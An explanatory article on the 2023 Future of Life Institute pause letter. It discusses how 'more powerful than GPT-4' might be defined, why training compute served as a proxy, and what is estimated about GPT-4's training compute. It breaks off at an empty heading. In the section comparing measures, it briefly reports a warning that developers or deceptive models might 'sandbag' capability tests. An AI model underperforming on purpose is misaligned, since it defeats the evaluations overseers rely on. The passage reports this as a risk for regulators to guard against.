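# The 2023 pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" limit and its translation into training compute

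## What did the pause letter ask for?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 30,000 people have signed. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had come out about a week before the date on the letter. FLI did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the amount of computation used to train it. To turn the demand into a usable rule, FLI and outside analysts had to choose a measure and estimate where GPT-4 stood on it.

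### Models, training runs and compute

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it could explain mathematical concepts and had passed a simulated bar exam in one of OpenAI's own tests.

A model of this kind consists mostly of parameters, often many billions of adjustable numbers that together determine its output for a given input. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, software feeds the model a vast amount of text. The software repeatedly has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar predictions a little more accurate. Developers usually follow this with shorter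 rounds of training that make the model better at answering questions and following instructions.

Almost all of this work is arithmetic. A single step, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. AI chips carry out enormous numbers of these steps in parallel, and developers link thousands of chips into a cluster for a single training run. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster does it, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

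A chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s performs 8.64 x 10^18 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). Training a model on 10,000 such chips for 100 days takes 8.64 x 10^24 FLOP in total, which is the model's training compute. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days.

Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training text. In the usual design, doubling either one roughly doubles the compute. Halving the parameters and quadrupling the text therefore produces a smaller model that takes about twice the compute to train. Size and compute are different quantities, though people who discussed the letter, including FLI, often used the terms interchangeably.

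According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), training a model like GPT-4 or Google's PaLM takes thousands of specialized chips and several months. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, estimates that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

### The pause and the tracking of compute

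FLI asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Verifying a pause and enforcing a moratorium both require a limit that outsiders can check, so the missing definition mattered in practice.

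FLI also called on developers and policymakers to work together on governance measures, including "oversight and tracking" of highly capable AI systems and of "large pools of computational capability", meaning big concentrations of chips. This demand had no time limit, so it would have led to a permanent system for monitoring hardware, regardless of what happened to the six-month pause. FLI did not connect it to the GPT-4 limit in the letter, but a government that tracked large clusters would have had much of what it needed to enforce a limit on compute.

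The letter also mentions compute when it quotes OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts to "limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. FLI answered, "We agree. That point is now." But FLI wanted nothing above GPT-4 during the pause, while a limit on the rate of growth would let each generation of models be bigger than the last by a smaller amount. A few lines after the quoted passage, OpenAI also wrote that major governments should have insight into training runs "above a certain scale". FLI did not quote that sentence, although it is closer to the letter's own demand for tracking.

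Work on systems no more powerful than GPT-4 was meant to continue. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it was not seeking a pause on "AI development in general", and it wanted research to go into making existing systems safer and more accurate. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) also exempted systems already on the market, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 during the pause. Some critics took the demand to be much broader. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, described it as a call to freeze both deployment and research for six months, which the text of the letter does not support.

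### From the letter to the policy brief

The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. According to FLI, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

FLI had meant to hold the text back until a set time, but someone shared it on social media early. It became public on 28–29 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a link to it on a forum at 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of the 28th in California if the forum's clock runs on universal time. Press coverage followed on the 29th, including a report in Fortune (2023) that introduced FLI as the creation of the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. (FLI has other founders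 as well.)

The letter leaked early, and pranksters added names before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had proper checks in place, which left some confusion about who had signed. FLI reported over 30,000 signatures in its 31 March newsletter, but its 5 May copy of the letter listed 27,565.

The FAQ appeared on 31 March and the policy brief on 12 April. Neither persuaded the laboratories to pause. In May, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

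### What "more powerful" could mean

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE reported. His company had the most to lose from a pause, but the complaint was fair because the letter gives no number or test for "more powerful than GPT-4", and its wording can be read in at least four ways.

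| Reading of "more powerful" | What one would compare | Can a laboratory know it before the training run? | Had OpenAI published it for GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Results on tests | Only as a forecast | Yes, for the tests it chose to report |
| Larger | Number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Trained with more compute | Total FLOP | Yes, approximately | No |
| Next in OpenAI's sequence | The model's name | Yes, the developer picks it | Yes |

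The most natural reading of "more powerful" is "more capable". FLI wrote elsewhere in the letter of "human-competitive" systems and of "emergent capabilities", abilities that appear in larger models without anyone having planned them. Reuters also read the demand this way. *Open letter urging to pause AI*, a message on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, includes a Reuters link about systems that "can outperform GPT-4". But developers can test what a model can do only once training is under way or over, and the pause applied to the training itself. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to predict the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. It would also have needed a way to rank models that beat GPT-4 at one task and lost to it at another.

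The letter's text also supports reading the limit as one on size, since FLI described the race it wanted to halt as one toward "ever-larger" models. The trade magazine Computing used "bigger than GPT-4" in the headline of *1000 researchers, CEOs*. FLI then adopted this reading in its FAQ, where it said the letter called for a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". This differs from the demand people had signed, because a developer can make a model more capable without adding parameters.

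FLI described the limit differently across its documents. In reply to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the same FAQ offered the total computation in a training run as a proxy and suggested that a pause "could, for example" apply above some threshold, which it did not specify. On the same day, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, attributed the growing power of models only partly to more compute, and also to more data and better algorithms. In the policy brief two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute described the target as experiments that would scale up both the "size and general capabilities" of the most powerful systems. Size and capabilities usually rose together in 2023, so the loose wording would have made little difference to an obvious case such as a much bigger successor to GPT-4. But whether the pause covered a smaller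 model with more training or a better method would have depended on which document a regulator used.

FLI stated at the top of the FAQ that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The FAQ's move to size and then to compute is therefore good evidence of what FLI had in mind by the end of March, but weaker evidence of what tens of thousands of signatories thought they were endorsing.

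The remaining possibility is that "more powerful than GPT-4" just meant GPT-5, a model that an earlier draft of the letter named. That limit would have been easy to apply to OpenAI but useless for other companies, which number their models differently or not at all. It would have been weak even for OpenAI, which chooses its own model names. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is probably coming sometime this summer*, Altman conceded that OpenAI could keep issuing versions of GPT-4.5 or "at some point you could call it five". OpenAI first used the name for a release on 7 August 2025, going by the date in AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025). That was more than two years after the letter, and a ban on "GPT-5" would have given the company a reason to wait even longer.

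### A level of danger or the frontier of the day

FLI might have set the limit at GPT-4 because it believed that more powerful systems would be dangerous. Or it might have chosen GPT-4 because that was the most advanced model available in March 2023, and "no further than this" was the simplest thing to ask.

The clearest statement on this came seven months later, in an argument on an online forum. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2023), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called pause advocacy "nebulous" and defended responsible scaling policies instead. Under such a policy, a company tests its models as it scales them up, stops scaling when they reach specified dangerous capabilities, and resumes once its safeguards are good enough. Hubinger liked that the restriction takes effect only when a model has a capability that could lead to harm.

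Anthony Aguirre, commenting under the username aaguirre, answered on the same day, 14 October 2023. He wrote that, as he saw it, FLI had not based its call on "any particular capability or risk" and was responding to the race to run ever bigger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety. The forum profile for aaguirre describes a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz who co-founded FLI, and FLI's May 2023 copy of the letter lists Aguirre as FLI's executive director.

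Aguirre was speaking personally and after the fact, in a debate where this answer suited his side, but the documents from 2023 mostly support it. In them, FLI identified no ability that would appear just beyond GPT-4, and its FAQ said of AI systems in general that "we don't know their upper bound". FLI also described the pause as a matter of "frontier runs by the largest of AI development efforts". The letter's claim that current systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and its words "That point is now", count against his answer. FLI evidently thought the technology had reached a stage at which carrying on blindly was reckless, but that judgement was about how little anyone knew of the next models and did not require GPT-4 to be at the edge of a known hazard.

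Others doubted that anyone could locate such an edge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He warned in TIME on 29 March that the key thresholds "may not be obvious" and that nobody could calculate them in advance. A year later Aguirre made a related argument in a statement from the Future of Life Institute (2024), criticising companies that would consider a pause only after their experiments had become "manifestly dangerous". If a laboratory cannot identify the danger point until after passing it, stopping at the current frontier is a reasonable precaution, and the choice of GPT-4 as the limit needs no further justification.

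It is less clear when the pause would have ended. In its FAQ, FLI described a pause "for 6 months", without the letter's "at least". In its policy brief, it called for the pause to last until laboratories had protocols that ensured safety. Aguirre went further, saying that work should not resume without an affirmative demonstration that the risk had gone. On that version, six months was a minimum and the pause could have lasted for years.

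The choice also affects how the limit should change over time. If GPT-4 had marked a level of danger, regulators would have had to lower any compute figure derived from it as better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. A marker of the frontier doesn't imply any such adjustment, because it only records how far the leading laboratory had publicly got by March 2023. Once several developers have trained past that point, regulators can no longer use it to decide where to stop them.

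## Why was training compute used to measure "more powerful"?

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that total training computation could stand in for "more powerful" and that most researchers at the time considered it "a good proxy", but it didn't name any of them. In its policy brief two weeks later, FLI wrote that compute "largely correlates" with a system's capabilities and the size of its risks. It added that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms.

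A pause needs a measure that both tracks how powerful a system is and can be checked by a regulator. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, asked what metric would capture the size of an AI system, who would measure it, and whether anyone could write the limit without leaving loopholes.

### A limit that applies before the model exists

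A regulator enforcing a pause can't test a model before it is trained, but the compute needed to train it can be estimated in advance. Developers choose the number of parameters and training tokens before they start, and the usual design takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Training 200 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 x 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that companies have good reason to estimate this accurately, because training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. European lawmakers relied on the same fact. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the Institute for Law & AI article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, states that developers allocate compute "upfront" and so can know before training ends whether they will cross a threshold.

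Later advocates of a pause chose compute for this reason too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI development, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk that lets authorities step in before dangerous capabilities appear.

A developer knows the amount of training compute in advance, but that makes compute a useful measure only if the amount also predicts something about the finished model. Most of the evidence that it does comes from scaling laws.

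### Scaling laws and the prediction of GPT-4's loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates the resources used in training to the model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token in a test text. The lower the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the larger the penalty for that token, and the loss is the average penalty.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the law in this form:

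L(C) = aC^b + c

- C is the training compute.
- L(C) is the loss of the finished model.
- a is a positive constant that sets the size of the part of the loss that more compute can reduce.
- b is a negative exponent that sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows.
- c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their loss on a dataset derived from its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the formula's constants a, b and c to the results. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company used the formula to predict the final loss without looking at any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of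 GPT-4's and kept the number of FLOP secret.

To illustrate such a forecast with invented constants, let C be compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and let a = 0.5, b = -0.1 and c = 1.

| Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | aC^b | Loss (aC^b + c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| 1/100,000 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.26 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The developer starts with only the three losses in the top rows, which are just enough to solve for the three constants. A real laboratory would use more runs because the measurements are noisy. With these constants, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^-0.1, or about 0.79. Going from a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to all of it takes four tenfold increases, which reduce that part from 1.26 to 0.50. Adding the floor of 1 gives a predicted loss of 1.50.

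If the penalties are natural logarithms, a loss of 2.26 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 10%. A loss of 1.50 means about 22%, and a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would reach only about 25%.

OpenAI's result supports part of FLI's answer, since it showed that compute predicted loss over a very wide range. But all the models in the fit shared one training method. A company with a better method would have different constants and could reach GPT-4's loss with less compute, so the law doesn't show that two laboratories using the same number of FLOP get equally good models. The law can rank training runs that use one method, but its curve is smooth around GPT-4, so it gives no reason to set the limit there.

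### From loss to abilities

Knowing that the loss will fall from 1.50 to 1.40 does not tell anyone whether the new model will be able to find security flaws or pass a medical exam. OpenAI tried to bridge this gap with HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It fitted the relation

-E[log(pass rate)] = αC^-k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%.

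OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. This time it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

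OpenAI did forecast a useful skill, but only on problems that every model in the comparison would solve at least once given enough attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The method can therefore project an ability that small models already show to some degree, but not the "emergent capabilities" that FLI had warned about in the letter, which small models lack entirely. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". On one test, Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

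Arithmetic in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, is a well-known example of a sudden gain. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 x 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers hides steady improvement until the answers are exactly right. According to the article, however, exact answers are often what matters, and it is difficult to find a smoother measure that predicts them. A regulator deciding on a training run in advance would have the same difficulty whichever side is right.

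Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to interpret or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the set-up. For example, performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in another. Lourie and colleagues used existing data, some of it from models with no more than a billion parameters, so the 39% may not apply to models of GPT-4's size. They also think better methods may make more tasks predictable.

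*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Owen, who could use a measure of compute to predict overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but could not predict performance on individual tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability across different model sizes and designs as long as the training data stays the same. Competing laboratories, however, use different data and do different amounts of work after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later work leads to large differences between models with similar training compute.

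FLI called training compute "a good proxy for how powerful" a model is, which was reasonable in 2023 if "powerful" meant generally capable. Compute was a much weaker guide to whether a model would have a particular dangerous skill.

### How the other measures compare

Compute has to be judged against the alternatives, and each of them has its own problems.

| Measure | When is it known? | Who can check it? | How could a developer get round it? |
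|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Before training | Anyone with access to the model's files | Train a smaller model on more text |
| Benchmark scores | During and after training | Testers with access to the model, though methods differ | Choose favourable tests or make the model underperform |
| Cost | As a budget before training, in full afterwards | Auditors with access to the accounts | Book spending under other projects |
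| Version number | Whenever the developer picks it | Anyone, once it is public | Choose another name |
| Training compute | As a plan before training, in full afterwards | The developer and whoever supplies the chips | Leave some of the work out of the count |

Benchmark scores come closest to the ordinary meaning of "more powerful", but OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 show why it would be hard to base a limit on them. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 70.0%. But on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, GPT-4 got 30 points out of 150 and GPT-3.5 got 36. A specialised system beat GPT-4 on a reading-comprehension test by 88.4 to 80.9. If a higher score on any single test made a system "more powerful than GPT-4", both GPT-3.5 and the specialised system would qualify. A regulator could use an average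 instead, but would have to decide which tests to include and how much each should count.

Test questions can also leak into the training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training set, so it left that benchmark out of its results. A company under regulation might also do badly on a test on purpose. Heim and Koessler warn of such "sandbagging" by developers or by deceptive models. They add that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and that testers struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability.

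A limit on the number of parameters would ignore the amount of training text. Heim and Koessler also point out that a developer can add many parameters to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token, without making it much more capable. They add that a developer can prune a finished model, removing parameters while keeping most of its abilities.

A model's measured cost depends on the accounting method. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives estimates of $70 million to $290 million for developing Gemini Ultra, a Google model, so even outside experts could disagree by a factor of four about the same system. A fixed limit in dollars would also permit ever larger training runs, because a dollar buys more compute over time. Heim and Koessler cite research in which that amount doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips. Cost is more useful as a second condition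 that exempts small developers, and California's legislature used it this way in a bill that the governor vetoed.

A limit based on version numbers fails for a different reason, which is that it can miss additions to an existing model. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 but was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", which Altman thought raised safety issues of their own. A ban on GPT-5 would not have covered that work, and a compute limit might have missed it too if the additions needed little extra training.

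Loss is closer to capability than compute is, and OpenAI could forecast it, but other companies could not have used it to compare their models with GPT-4. A loss figure depends on the text used to measure it, and OpenAI had used its own private code.

Some researchers prefer "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods by counting the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without them. Calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance and applying it to the trained model, so it has the same difficulties as testing. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

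They also rank eleven possible measures, from the model's design to actual harm. They rate training compute only "medium" for its correlation with risk, below loss and capability tests, but "high" for ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention and external verification. They call the ranking a first pass, and it rests on their own judgement, but it shows that they prefer compute mainly for practical reasons.

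### A first filter

Heim and Koessler make almost the same case for compute thresholds in general as the Institute for Law & AI article. Compute correlates with capability. It is a single number that developers can estimate before training and others can check afterwards, and a developer that uses less of it without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold applies to rich companies but not to universities and start-ups.

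Outsiders can check compute without seeing a company's secrets. Cloud providers bill customers by the chip-hour, so they can roughly estimate the total from their records without knowing the model's design or training data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are physical objects made by a few companies, whereas people can copy and share data, algorithms and finished models. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent sources.

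Measuring training compute is less straightforward in practice. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two methods, one based on the hardware and one on the model's parameters, in the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They still see a need for a common standard. There is also disagreement about what to count. The EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, and producing artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because scaling laws describe that run and because developers fine-tune a model so often that measuring every version would be impractical.

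Their choice of training compute would leave a gap in a pause. By their own 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run, but improvements made after that run could be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. A company could therefore have made GPT-4 considerably more capable while barely adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies a similar gap for compute spent when people use a finished model, which can also improve its answers, but it still calls training thresholds "a useful pre-screen".

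Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Some small models are also dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers used to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. A compute threshold designed for large language models would not cover such a specialised tool.

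For these reasons, both works recommend compute only as a first filter. A developer who crosses the threshold must notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results determine which safeguards the model needs. Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU applies extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, without first having to show that a platform is harmful.

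FLI wanted to use compute for something more drastic: prohibiting any training run above the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should pair crude measures with less burdensome and less final requirements, and a ban on training is burdensome and, for the run in question, final. They allow precautionary measures based on compute, provided that developers can have them lifted if they prove unnecessary. They also think that stricter rules call for higher thresholds. A temporary pause that applied only above the most advanced public model of the day would fit those conditions fairly well.

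In the second stage of a filter, evaluators test the models it catches and clear the ones that prove harmless. A pause rules out this stage because nobody trains those models, so a developer cannot show that its model was safe. FLI therefore made the end of the pause depend on shared safety protocols instead of test results. This made the exact position of the threshold more important than it would be in a filter, where the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake faces only some paperwork and a round of testing.

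## How much computation did it take to train GPT-4?

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Analysts most often cite an estimate of about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Several other estimates fall between 2 x 10^25 and 3 x 10^25 FLOP. Some of the estimates share inputs that only OpenAI could confirm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

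### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 does not disclose the training compute, the model's size, the hardware or how OpenAI built the dataset. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public internet data and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. OpenAI said it withheld the other details because of "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It planned to share more technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

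OpenAI had been more open about GPT-3 in 2020 than about GPT-4. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 3.14 x 10^23 FLOP of training compute. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI stopped documenting its models in such detail with GPT-3.5 in 2022.

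Patel and Wong (2023) did not believe the safety reason. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, they wrote that OpenAI was keeping the design closed because "what they've built is replicable". They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to match GPT-4 soon. OpenAI also withheld the compute total, although that single number would have helped a rival much less than the design.

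### Estimating from the hardware

Analysts can estimate training compute from the chips a developer used:

training compute = number of chips x peak speed per chip x utilization x training time in seconds

The peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that never waits for data. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or other chips, or while engineers recover from faults. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the group's database, puts utilization in large training runs at typically 30% to 50%.

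The guide applies the formula to an image model for which OpenAI had reported about 2,500 chip-days of work on Nvidia's V100. The V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 x 10^14 FLOP/s. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the total is 2,500 days x 86,400 seconds per day x 1.25 x 10^14 FLOP/s x 0.3, or 8.1 x 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI had supplied the most important input for that model, the number of chip-days, but it supplied none of the inputs for GPT-4.

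Around the time of GPT-4's release, a participant in an online forum tried anyway. The estimate assumed 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at 50% utilization for 90 days:

25,000 x 3 x 10^14 x 0.5 x 90 x 86,400 ≈ 2.9 x 10^25 FLOP

The chip speed is about right. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.12 x 10^14 FLOP/s for the A100. The other inputs were less reliable. The figure of 25,000 chips came from a Morgan Stanley research note about a different model. Boughedda, reporting on the note for a financial news site, quoted the bank's analysts as thinking that "GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs". The forum participant assumed that OpenAI had used the same machine for GPT-4.

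The participant also inferred the training time. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the participant guessed that it had used the machine to train GPT-3.5 until three or four months before that. Someone replied that GPT-3.5 had been available since March 2022, which could have left five or six months for GPT-4. Using 180 days in the formula doubles the result to 5.8 x 10^25 FLOP.

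Patel and Wong published their much more detailed account on 10 July 2023. They said they gathered the information "from many sources" and named none of them. Only paying subscribers could read the compute figures, but a summary leaked on Twitter within a day. Thompson (2023) reproduced it in *GPT-4*, a web page that tracks what is known about the model. According to the summary, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization, for a total of about 2.15 x 10^25 FLOP. The low utilization was partly due to "an absurd number of failures", after which engineers had to restart from saved copies of the model.

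A year later, another SemiAnalysis article, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), gave the same total and number of days but only about 20,000 chips. It did not state a utilization for GPT-4, but its figures imply 40% to 44% under the formula.

| Estimate | A100 chips | Days | Utilization | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum participant | 25,000 | 90 | 50% | 2.9 x 10^25 |
| Patel and Wong, from the leaked summary | about 25,000 | 90–100 | 32–36% | 2.15 x 10^25 |
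| Patel and Nishball | about 20,000 | 90–100 | about 42% (implied) | 2.15 x 10^25 |

SemiAnalysis reduced its estimate of the number of chips by a fifth but didn't change its estimate of the total computation. If it had calculated the total from the chips, the total should have fallen too, unless it had also learned that utilization was higher. It may have got the total another way.

### Estimating from parameters and tokens

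The alternative is the rule of about six FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token:

training compute = 6 x active parameters x training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP needed per parameter to train the model on one token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. In the backward pass, the software works back from the prediction error to find out how each parameter contributed to it. This takes one multiplication and one addition to pass the error back to earlier parts of the model, and another of each to work out how the parameter should change, for a total of four FLOP.

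*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by a team at OpenAI, uses this rule, which leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the others in the same passage. That computation is a small share of the total if the model's internal width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token) is much greater than a twelfth of the passage length. The leaked summary gives a passage length of about 8,000 tokens for GPT-4. If GPT-4 was about as wide as GPT-3, which used roughly 12,200 numbers per token, the rule leaves out only about 5% of the total.

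For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 x 175 billion x 300 billion, or 3.15 x 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the listed value.

GPT-4's training compute is harder to estimate because GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model. According to the leaked summary, it has 16 blocks of parameters, called experts, with about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion that every token uses, for a total of about 1.8 trillion. But the model sends each token to only two experts, so only about 277 billion parameters (2 × 111 billion + 55 billion) are active for each token, which the summary rounds to 280 billion.

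According to the summary, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reportedly went through the text twice and the code four times, and the 13 trillion includes these repeats. A compute estimate should count them, because a second pass over the same text takes as much computation as the first.

6 x 280 billion x 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP

Someone who put all 1.8 trillion parameters into the formula would get 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP, more than six times as much.

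### Whether the agreement means anything

The two methods give nearly the same answer, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs had come from different people. Both sets of inputs came from the same leak, and the arithmetic suggests that SemiAnalysis may have derived one from the other. With the unrounded 277 billion active parameters, the formula gives 2.16 x 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the leaked total. Dividing the leaked total by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives a utilization of 35% over 90 days and 32% over 100 days, close to the leaked range.

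So SemiAnalysis could have calculated the total from parameters and tokens, and then the utilization from the total. That would explain why the total stayed the same when the number of chips changed. If so, the hardware figures show only that the total is plausible, since a utilization of 32% to 44% is normal for a run of this size. But Patel and Wong may have had a source for the total itself.

The summary also contains at least one mistake. It gives the computation needed to produce a single token as about 560 trillion FLOP, but two FLOP for each of 280 billion parameters is 560 billion. The error doesn't affect the training total, but it is a reason for caution about the public figures, which come from a third party's summary of a paywalled article that relied on anonymous sources.

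An earlier rumour gives some support to the figure for the model's size. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported in June that George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which also comes to about 1.8 trillion. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that such information "is passed around". If so, Hotz and SemiAnalysis may have heard it from the same people.

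Their agreement on the total number of parameters is weak evidence about compute, because compute depends on how many parameters each token uses. For 13 trillion training tokens, Hotz's version gives 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP if each token uses one expert and 3.4 x 10^25 if it uses two.

OpenAI's spending offers a more independent check, because the figure for it doesn't depend on anything SemiAnalysis heard about the model. *Report on Frontier Model Training* cites leaked figures in which OpenAI projected expenses of $416 million for computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. The SemiAnalysis summary assumes a price of about $1 per A100-hour, which is a guess. At that price and 34% utilization, the entire $416 million would have bought about 1.6 x 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4's final training run probably used well below this, because the money also had to cover data, experiments and other models.

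### An estimate a hundred times larger

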